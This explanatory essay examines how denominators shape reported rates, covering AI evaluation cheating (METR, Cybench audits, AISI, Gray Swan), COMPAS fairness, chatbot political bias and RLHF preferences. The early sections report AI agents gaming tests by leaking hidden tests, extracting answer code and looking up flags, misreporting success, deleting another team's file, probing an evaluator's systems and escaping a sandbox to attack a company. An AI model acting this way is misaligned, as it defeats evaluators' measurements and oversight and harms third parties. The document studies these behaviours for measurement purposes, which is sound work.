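METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and an entire day. METR uses the model's successes and failures to fit a curve of how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

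In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption about the model's ability |
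|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in its honest runs on similar tasks |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | It could have done these tasks honestly |

The way an evaluator counts cheating runs can change the estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose that in 20 runs on tasks of the same length, a model succeeds without cheating in six, fails without cheating in six and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 30% (6 of 20) if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% (6 of 12) if the evaluator drops them and 70% (14 of 20) if the evaluator counts them as successes. The 30% rate suggests a time horizon shorter than these tasks, and the 70% rate suggests a longer one.

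METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is the right choice for measuring how much honest work a model does when left alone. It probably underestimates what the model could do, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved without one. Counting cheating runs as successes is probably too generous, because models take some shortcuts on tasks they could not have solved otherwise. Dropping these runs gives an accurate estimate only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimated time horizon is too long.

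Dropping runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. Such a model completes nearly all the short tasks, which shows only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, extrapolated from tasks that take people a day at most.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating run it missed would count as an honest success. The way cheating runs are counted also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly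 beyond the state of the art, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Cheating as a share of runs and as a share of passes

Three audits of Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, produced very different estimates of cheating. In each challenge, an agent has to break into or analyse software to find a secret string called a flag. The challenges come from past competitions, and solutions to many of them are online.

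Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, reported that 0.3% of logs contained a solution that succeeded because of cheating. A log, or trace, is the record of one run. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used an auditing tool called Meerkat and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). In *Every Model Cheats*, written for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 of the challenges and found cheating in 78 of 210 passes (37.1%).

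The highest estimate is about 124 times the lowest, but the two have different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs and Dreadnode by successful ones. The two kinds of rate are related by

cheated share of passes = cheated passes as a share of all runs ÷ pass rate

Dreadnode's 22 models made 506 attempts with no instruction against cheating, and 78 of those attempts (15.4%) were cheated passes. Dividing 15.4% by the pass rate of 41.5% gives the 37.1% share of passes. The change of denominator therefore accounts for a factor of 2.4, but Dreadnode's 15.4% is still about 51 times CAISI's 0.3%. The Meerkat and Dreadnode estimates are both shares of passes, so the denominator explains none of the elevenfold difference between them.

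Stein and colleagues write that cheating was about four times as prevalent in their audit as in earlier work. That ratio seems to come from comparing their 16 cases with CAISI's four, without adjusting for how many runs each team examined.

The choice of models explains some of the remaining gap. CAISI traced three of its four cases to GPT-5 and one to OpenAI's o3. Its logs also covered at least nine other models, many of them older, which never succeeded by cheating and so lowered the average. The rate also depends on the tasks. On CAISI's own version of another benchmark, CVE-Bench, cheating accounted for 4.8% of logs with a successful solution, 16 times the Cybench rate. Agents often crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

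The teams also counted different things. CAISI counted only solutions that resulted from cheating, and a person checked each one. It also saw many failed attempts, and every model tried to guess a flag at least once, but the 0.3% excludes these. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the run contained any sign of cheating, such as a web search that named the competition, even if the search found nothing useful. They also counted attempts in runs that failed, and found at least one attempt in 167 of the 506 runs (33.0%).

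No rule in these 506 runs forbade searching the web, and 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved a web search. Much of this behaviour was therefore not cheating under a strict definition, which requires the task to forbid the method used, though an agent could perhaps have inferred that looking up the answer defeats the purpose of a puzzle. When the instructions did forbid searching, the share of passes obtained by cheating fell to 14.7%, and with a sterner warning of automatic failure it fell to 5.9%.

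### What happens to the score without cheating

Kouremetis and colleagues argue that evaluators should report a solve rate, which counts only clean passes, alongside the usual pass rate. Excluding the 78 cheated passes leaves 132 clean passes in 506 runs, which lowers the score from 41.5% to 26.1%. The drop was much larger for some models. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but only two cleanly, which the researchers describe as a fivefold inflation of its score.

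The solve rate treats cheating as failure, like METR's estimate of 11.3 hours. Dreadnode's experiment offers a partial check on that treatment, because the same models also attempted the same challenges under instructions not to cheat:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, cheating runs count as failures | 132 ÷ 506 | 26.1% |
| No rule, cheating runs dropped | 132 ÷ 339 | 38.9% |
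| No rule, all passes count | 210 ÷ 506 | 41.5% |
| Clean passes with a rule against cheating | 174 ÷ 483 | 36.0% |
| Clean passes with a severe warning | 174 ÷ 506 | 34.4% |

Once told to solve the challenges honestly, the models solved about a third more that way, so 26.1% understates what they could do. Excluding the cheating runs gives a much closer estimate, and the remaining difference could be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. With no rule, it passed 19 challenges, 11 of them with signs of cheating. With the ordinary rule, it passed 20 and cheated on none, so most of its shortcuts were apparently unnecessary.

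This does not mean METR should have dropped its cheating runs, because its longest tasks may have been beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Cybench's medium-difficulty challenges were within reach of many of these models. A second set of runs with a stronger rule against cheating would be more informative than any of the three treatments, if the model obeyed the rule.

### "Every model cheated"

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI) reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates for the five models, with 475 runs each. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% (about 37 runs), and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1% (about 67 runs). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs.

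The statement that every model cheated would probably have been true even if the models had cheated much less often because, as with repeated attacks, it depends on the number of attempts. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a more than 99% chance of cheating at least once in 475 independent runs, and the chance that five such models all do so is about 96%.

AISI's rates and Dreadnode's attempt rates have the same denominator, all runs, and three models appear in both. The table therefore holds the model and the denominator constant:

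| Model | AISI | Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | With a rule | With a severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

The remaining differences come from the tasks, the instructions, the method of detection and chance. Chance is a serious problem in the last three columns, each based on 23 runs per model. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that putting the same model through the challenges twice could give results that differ by about four tasks, or 17 percentage points. The fall in GPT-5.4's rate from 56.5% to 8.7% is much too large to be explained by chance. Opus 4.7 cheated more than GPT-5.5 with no rule and less in AISI's test, but neither difference is large enough to establish that the models' order changed.

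AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and describes its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed cases. Asking the models would not have solved this, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A rate per run also ignores how serious the cheating was. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A rate per run would count that the same as searching for the answer online.

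### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

Gray Swan designed its reward-hacking benchmark, part of the tracker it launched in December 2026, to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant of a scenario. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a store of software files that several teams share. One agent failed by deleting a large file another team was still using and finishing without filing a report. Gray Swan therefore defines cheating more broadly than METR does, including crossing a boundary as well as deceiving a scoring system.

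These are some of the results:

| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios, then averages the shares equally. Each scenario contributes up to 4 percentage points, however many variants it has. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could mean that it nearly always cheats in one scenario and almost never in the others, or that it cheats about one time in 25 in every scenario. In the first case, a company could avoid most of the cheating by not using the model for one kind of task, but that wouldn't work in the second.

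According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which a buyer with a particular use in mind should prefer to the average. The average still limits the possible cheating rates in individual scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8% across 25 scenarios, so it cannot have cheated in more than 20% of runs in any one of them (0.8% × 25). Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, because cheating in every run of 15 would give an average of only 60%.

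Small differences between models mean little with so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance.

### From tempting scenarios to ordinary work

Gray Swan weights all situations equally, regardless of how often agents meet them at work. Suppose that one ordinary task in 100 offers a shortcut as tempting as those in the benchmark, and that agents never cheat on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra would then cheat on about one task in 12,500 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about one in 160. If such shortcuts were ten times as common, both rates would be ten times as high. The benchmark does not measure how common these shortcuts are.

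Studies of real work give some idea of the rates, although they use other units and definitions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating spoiled METR's measurement. Transformer reports that it did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. In a later replay, the figure was 0.135%. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, calculator hacking, a narrower trick, appeared in about 0.035% of GPT-5.4's replies.

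Collections of complaints cannot show the share of tasks in which agents cheat. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users reported and classifies 217, or 6.0% of these complaints, as reward hacking.

Tempting scenarios are still useful because cheating is rare, so a random sample of ordinary work would need to be very large, and some of the cheating in it would be hard to recognise. METR (2025) found that the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of cheating and similar behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of other runs. That false positive rate is six times GPT-6.2 Astra's score. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a monitor by planting shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used them.

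Cheating in a test may also predict worse behaviour elsewhere. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports this argument for low-stakes tests. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cheating on a test can also do harm itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. These examples show that a high cheating rate is a reason for concern, but they don't show how to convert it into a probability of serious harm.

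The main objection is that the rate depends on the scenarios as much as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Including more scenarios of the second kind could greatly raise the average cheating rate without any change in the models. On another test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the highest rate among 13 models was only 13.9%.

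Running every model on the same scenarios makes the comparison fairer, but the result may still depend on which scenarios the designer chose. In Dreadnode's tests, Anthropic's models attempted to cheat in 44.2% of runs when no rule forbade it, compared with 37.0% for xAI's. With the severe warning, the rates were 6.5% for Anthropic's models and 23.9% for xAI's. Testing only without a rule would therefore have made Anthropic's models look slightly worse, while testing only with the warning would have made xAI's look much worse. If evaluators publish the rate under each instruction, a company can use the one closest to the instructions its own agents will receive.

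## How fairness measures depend on who is in the denominator

A fairness measure compares a rate, often an error rate, between groups of people. The evaluator must decide which members of each group to count, and two evaluators who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts in several parts of the United States have used its scores in decisions about release, sentencing and parole.

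### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records to see who had reoffended within two years, which it defined as a new arrest. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated every score above 4 as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

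| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica calculated COMPAS's false positive rates among defendants who did not reoffend. In that group, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) as higher risk. The false negative rates, calculated among defendants who did reoffend, were the shares rated as low risk: 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

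Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, used defendants rated higher-risk as the denominator and measured the share who reoffended, which is called the positive predictive value (PPV). In ProPublica's data, the PPV was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Northpointe argued that the rating was about equally accurate for both groups and therefore unbiased.

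The two denominators are easy to mix up, as ProPublica did in its reply to Northpointe. It wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of higher-risk Black defendants and 23% of comparable white ones, but those are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the gap is small and runs the other way.

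### Why both sides' figures were right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are linked by simple algebra. (She later led the work on comparing attack success rates.) For any group, let

- *p* be the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends;
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates higher risk;
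- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk;
- PPV be the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.

Correct higher-risk ratings make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong ones make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. The ratio of wrong to correct ratings is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so

(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

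FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting in the unrounded rates gives

Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45%

White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23%

Both sides therefore calculate their figures from the same counts. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they must also differ in their false positive rate, their false negative rate, or both.

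The identity does not fix the size of the gap, however. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributed a factor of 1.63, and the difference in false negative rates a further 1.38, while the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduced the ratio by a factor of 0.85. A designer can choose which of the rates to equalise. The table keeps the white defendants' rates as they were and shows what would have to happen to the rates for Black defendants:

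| Rates made equal | Rate that must differ | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
| False positive and false negative rates | PPV | 70% | 59% |

The first option would miss about two thirds of Black reoffenders, which Chouldechova considers a substantial loss of accuracy. She suggests the third may be preferable in some cases. A designer could approach it by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but then two people with the same score could get different ratings because of their race.

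Chouldechova's identity applies to a yes-or-no rating. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* of the people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- *Balance for the negative class:* people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
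- *Balance for the positive class:* people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the two groups have the same base rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The mixture formula shows why. Suppose a score meets all three conditions, and let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Rearranging gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too. The base rates can differ only if *x* equals 1, which forces *y* to equal 0 and makes the score perfect.

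Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds wherever the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

Later work has extended the result and looked for ways around it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker version of calibration that a score can satisfy together with equal error rates, even when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. Someone must still decide whether this version preserves the benefits of calibration.

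### The case for each side

ProPublica's best argument considers a defendant who will not reoffend. That person cares more about the chance of getting a wrong rating than about whether the rating is equally accurate for the Black and white defendants who received it. In Broward County, that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

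Chouldechova expresses the harm as extra time served. If a higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 extra months (12 × 44.9%), compared with 2.8 for white defendants who would not have reoffended. The gap persisted among people with few or no prior offences. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong higher-risk rating were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

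Critics also objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low. Counting only scores of 8 or more as high risk reduced the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also wrongly concludes from likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black one. A likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, only measures how much a higher score changes the odds of reoffending. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, but their starting odds were 1.06 and 0.65. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratios gives odds of 1.71 and 1.45, or probabilities of 63% and 59%. A higher score was more informative about white defendants, but those who received one were slightly less likely to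 reoffend than Black defendants who did.

Northpointe's best argument is from the point of view of the judge, who knows a defendant's score but not what the defendant will do. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for another, judges would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently because of race. Unequal false positive rates can also arise without unequal treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that with one cut-off for everyone, a group's false positive rate rises with its base rate of reoffending. A higher false positive rate could mean that the group faces a lower cut-off, which would be discrimination, or only that more of its members reoffend.

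Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness. Suppose that everyone in two rooms holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever this chance is above 50%. In the first room, half of the coins have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. Half of the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the program wrongly predicts heads for 20% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second, although it treats every coin the same way and nobody could predict better.

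The coin example is also a problem for Northpointe, because the PPV is 80% in one room and 60% in the other. The printed chances are calibrated, but neither the PPV nor the error rates are equal across the two rooms.

A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every system but argues that his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. This seems right for COMPAS. The program cannot observe a defendant's true chance of reoffending, so it infers it from answers about matters such as housing, employment and friends' criminal behaviour, which may be more informative about one group than another. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and they are probably best used as a reason to investigate.

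### People whom the police arrest

Both sides counted a person as a reoffender if the police arrested them again. Someone who committed another crime but was never caught therefore appears in the data as a non-reoffender, and would count as a false positive if COMPAS had rated them higher risk. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so the data may contain many such people.

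If police catch reoffenders in some groups more often than in others, the recorded base rates are wrong by different amounts. Many people take the impossibility results to mean that unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal base rates and would disappear if the groups reoffended equally often. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, tested this view by assuming that white defendants in Broward County had in fact reoffended as often as Black defendants. Under that assumption, about 12% of all white defendants would be reoffenders whom the police never caught.

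The true error rates depend on how COMPAS rated these hidden reoffenders. Applying the study's formulas to ProPublica's counts gives white defendants a false positive rate between 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and a false negative rate between 37% and 60%, compared with 28%. Equal reoffending would therefore not have removed the disparity, and in most of the possible cases the disparity would have been larger than ProPublica reported. Northpointe's finding would also be in doubt, because the PPV for white defendants could be between 59% and 94%.

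These results follow from an assumption and are not estimates of how often white defendants really reoffended. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues also assume that police made no false arrests and caught every Black reoffender.

The direction of the error varies between crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but that Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The paper also examines nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. For murder and rape, the rates were similar.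 These data also omit crimes that nobody reported to the police.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that making a score fairer may reduce its accuracy less than people suppose, because arrests and crimes differ. If arrests misrepresent offending, an adjustment that makes a score worse at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting crimes. This holds only if the adjustment corrects the error in the arrest data. An adjustment suited to drug offences could make predictions of robbery less accurate.

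Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. The extra reoffenders raise the base rates and the PPVs. They have little effect on the false positive rate, because its denominator contains only non-reoffenders, or on the false negative rate if their scores were similar to those of the other reoffenders. The mistake therefore affects Northpointe's measure, PPV, more than ProPublica's error rates.

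### Political bias in chatbots

Measures of bias in chatbots also depend on which responses an evaluator counts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That denominator includes responses about recipes, homework and code, where political bias would be hard to express.

OpenAI did not publish the rate of bias among politically relevant responses, or the share of all responses that they make up. Under the subgroup bound, up to 1% of politically relevant responses could be biased if they made up 1% of all responses (0.01% ÷ 1%), and up to 10% could be if they made up only 0.1%. People were then sending 18 billion messages a week, so a rate of 0.01% would amount to 1.8 million biased responses a week.

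The company's test set has a much narrower population, about 500 prompts on 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural debates. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one slightly liberal, one slightly conservative, and one emotionally charged question from each side. One charged conservative question, for example, is why the military isn't being used to secure the border. GPT-5 thinking, also one of the models tested, graded each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including personal opinions and one-sided coverage.

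OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Among older models, o3 had the worst score, 0.138, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores measure the severity of bias, so 0.138 is not directly comparable with 0.01% of responses. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero, and the company doesn't say what minimum score counted as a sign of bias in real traffic.

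Two fifths of the test prompts are charged, but OpenAI says typical use resembles the milder ones. If a model scored 0.02 on mild prompts and 0.20 on charged ones, it would average 0.092 on the test set but 0.024 in traffic where 2% of political questions were charged.

The share of all responses that are biased also cannot show whether a chatbot treats both sides equally. That share could be below 0.01% even if every biased response favoured the same party. In OpenAI's tests, strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than conservative ones did, a difference that appears only when the two groups are scored separately. Anthropic's test compares the two sides directly by giving a model pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, so the denominator is the number of pairs.

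Ordinary users may notice a slant that is rare in overall traffic. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because the study covered only topics where a slant was most likely. It also measured perceived slant, which depends on who is judging.

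In October 2024, OpenAI studied a different kind of bias by changing the user's name while keeping the request the same. It reported harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some types of task with older models. Because the paired requests were identical, differences in what men and women ask could not affect the comparison. The political test also holds the topic constant, but it varies the wording of the question rather than the user's identity, so neither study can replace the other.

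### Bias training that helped on average

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the study in which pooling hid the side effects of bias training, used three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers trained each one on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, a bias benchmark with 58,492 multiple-choice questions. They used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer a chosen answer to a rejected one. They then tested the models on gender and other attributes, such as age, religion and disability.

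Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. One mentions that two preschools have a male and a female teacher and asks who the bad teacher is. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include enough information to answer.

With both halves pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. The separate results for physical appearance were very different:

| Model | Change on ambiguous questions | Change on clear questions | Change on all questions |
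|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 points | +25.1 points | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 points | +20.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 points | +8.8 points | +3.2 points |

The pooled result depends on the benchmark's equal split between the two kinds of question. Llama's pooled accuracy on physical appearance would have fallen if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen.

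The evidence for other attributes is weaker. On ambiguous questions, Llama's accuracy fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation (p = 0.003) and by 4.0 points for disability (p = 0.011). The other two models improved on disability, and their declines on sexual orientation were not statistically significant. With nine untargeted attributes and three models, the study made 27 such comparisons, so one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. Neither of Llama's two results would remain significant after a standard correction for 27 tests, but the decline in accuracy on physical appearance would, and all three models showed it. Some of the statistics also contain errors, including an impossible p-value of 1.611 for Qwen.

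The denominator also changes in Mistral's results. Before training, the model often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed, and the published accuracies exclude those responses. On 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it gave 757 valid answers before training and 787 afterwards. Counting invalid answers as wrong would reduce the decline in accuracy from 11.0 points to 7.6.

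A fall in accuracy doesn't establish that the models became more prejudiced. The study counted wrong answers without checking whether they matched a stereotype, so a model that simply guessed at random more often would get the same result. The large gains on clear questions fit that explanation, since the training may have made the models less cautious in general. Even so, a company that saw only the pooled figures would not know that its model had become more likely to guess about people from their looks.

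### Overlapping groups

A system can be fair when people are grouped one way and unfair when they are grouped another way. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that its scores had similar predictive value for Black and white defendants in the Broward data. But among people rated high risk, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. By Northpointe's standard, the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's.

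An assessment can be fair by race and fair by sex but unfair to groups defined by both, such as Black women. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of 40% for Black men and white women and 20% for Black women and white men, with equal numbers of non-reoffenders in all four groups. The rate is then 30% for each race and each sex, although Black men and white women who do not reoffend are twice as likely as the other non-reoffenders to be wrongly flagged. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) shows that the main fairness criteria all allow this kind of disparity. It also proves that removing bias across one classification can make it impossible to remove it across another.

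Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so nine attributes produce 512. If groups can also be defined by only some of the attributes, as "women over 60" is, there are 3⁹, or 19,683, groups, including the whole population. A test with 10,000 cases would average about 20 per combination. If none of the 20 cases in a group failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Comparing each of the 512 groups with the average at the usual 5% level would also produce about 26 false alarms.

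Real groups vary in size, which makes the problem worse. ProPublica's table of error rates covers 7,214 defendants, and the records put 1,064 of them in four racial categories other than Black and white. Dividing those 1,064 people by two sexes and three age bands as well would give 24 groups with an average of 44 people. If half of a group of 44 did not reoffend, its false positive rate would be calculated from 22 people, and an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

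Some newer methods try to protect many overlapping groups without testing each one in isolation. In multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, the designer first specifies a large collection of groups, such as all those that a simple rule can describe. An algorithm then searches for a group in which people with a particular score reoffend noticeably more or less often than the score implies, corrects the score for those people, and searches again. It stops when it finds no group with an error above a chosen tolerance.

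An advantage of measuring fairness across many overlapping groups is that each person's data count towards every group they belong to, and the data required grow much more slowly than the number of groups. By a standard statistical bound, estimating a rate in all 19,683 groups at once takes about 3.7 times as many cases per group as estimating it in one, for the same accuracy and 95% confidence. But each group must be large enough to supply those cases, so the guarantee is weak or absent for very small groups. Searching a large collection of groups for the worst-treated one can also take too much computing time, and the designer needs data on the attributes that define the groups.

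The impossibility results also apply to multicalibration. A score that is calibrated for every group will still have unequal error rates wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every individual, so the designer can't avoid the reference class problem by adding ever narrower groups. Somebody still has to decide which groups to include and how small they can be.

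## How preference scores depend on whose judgments are pooled

ProPublica could check COMPAS's predictions against imperfect arrest records. Developers have no such record of whether a chatbot gave good advice about a difficult parent, so they ask people which of two responses they prefer. A preference score summarises those people's judgments, so it can change when different people are asked.

### What agreement with human raters measures

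In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train a chatbot to write responses that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If response A has reward *a* and response B has reward *b*,

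probability that a rater prefers A = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward model's agreement with humans is the share of comparisons in which it gives the rater's chosen response the higher score.

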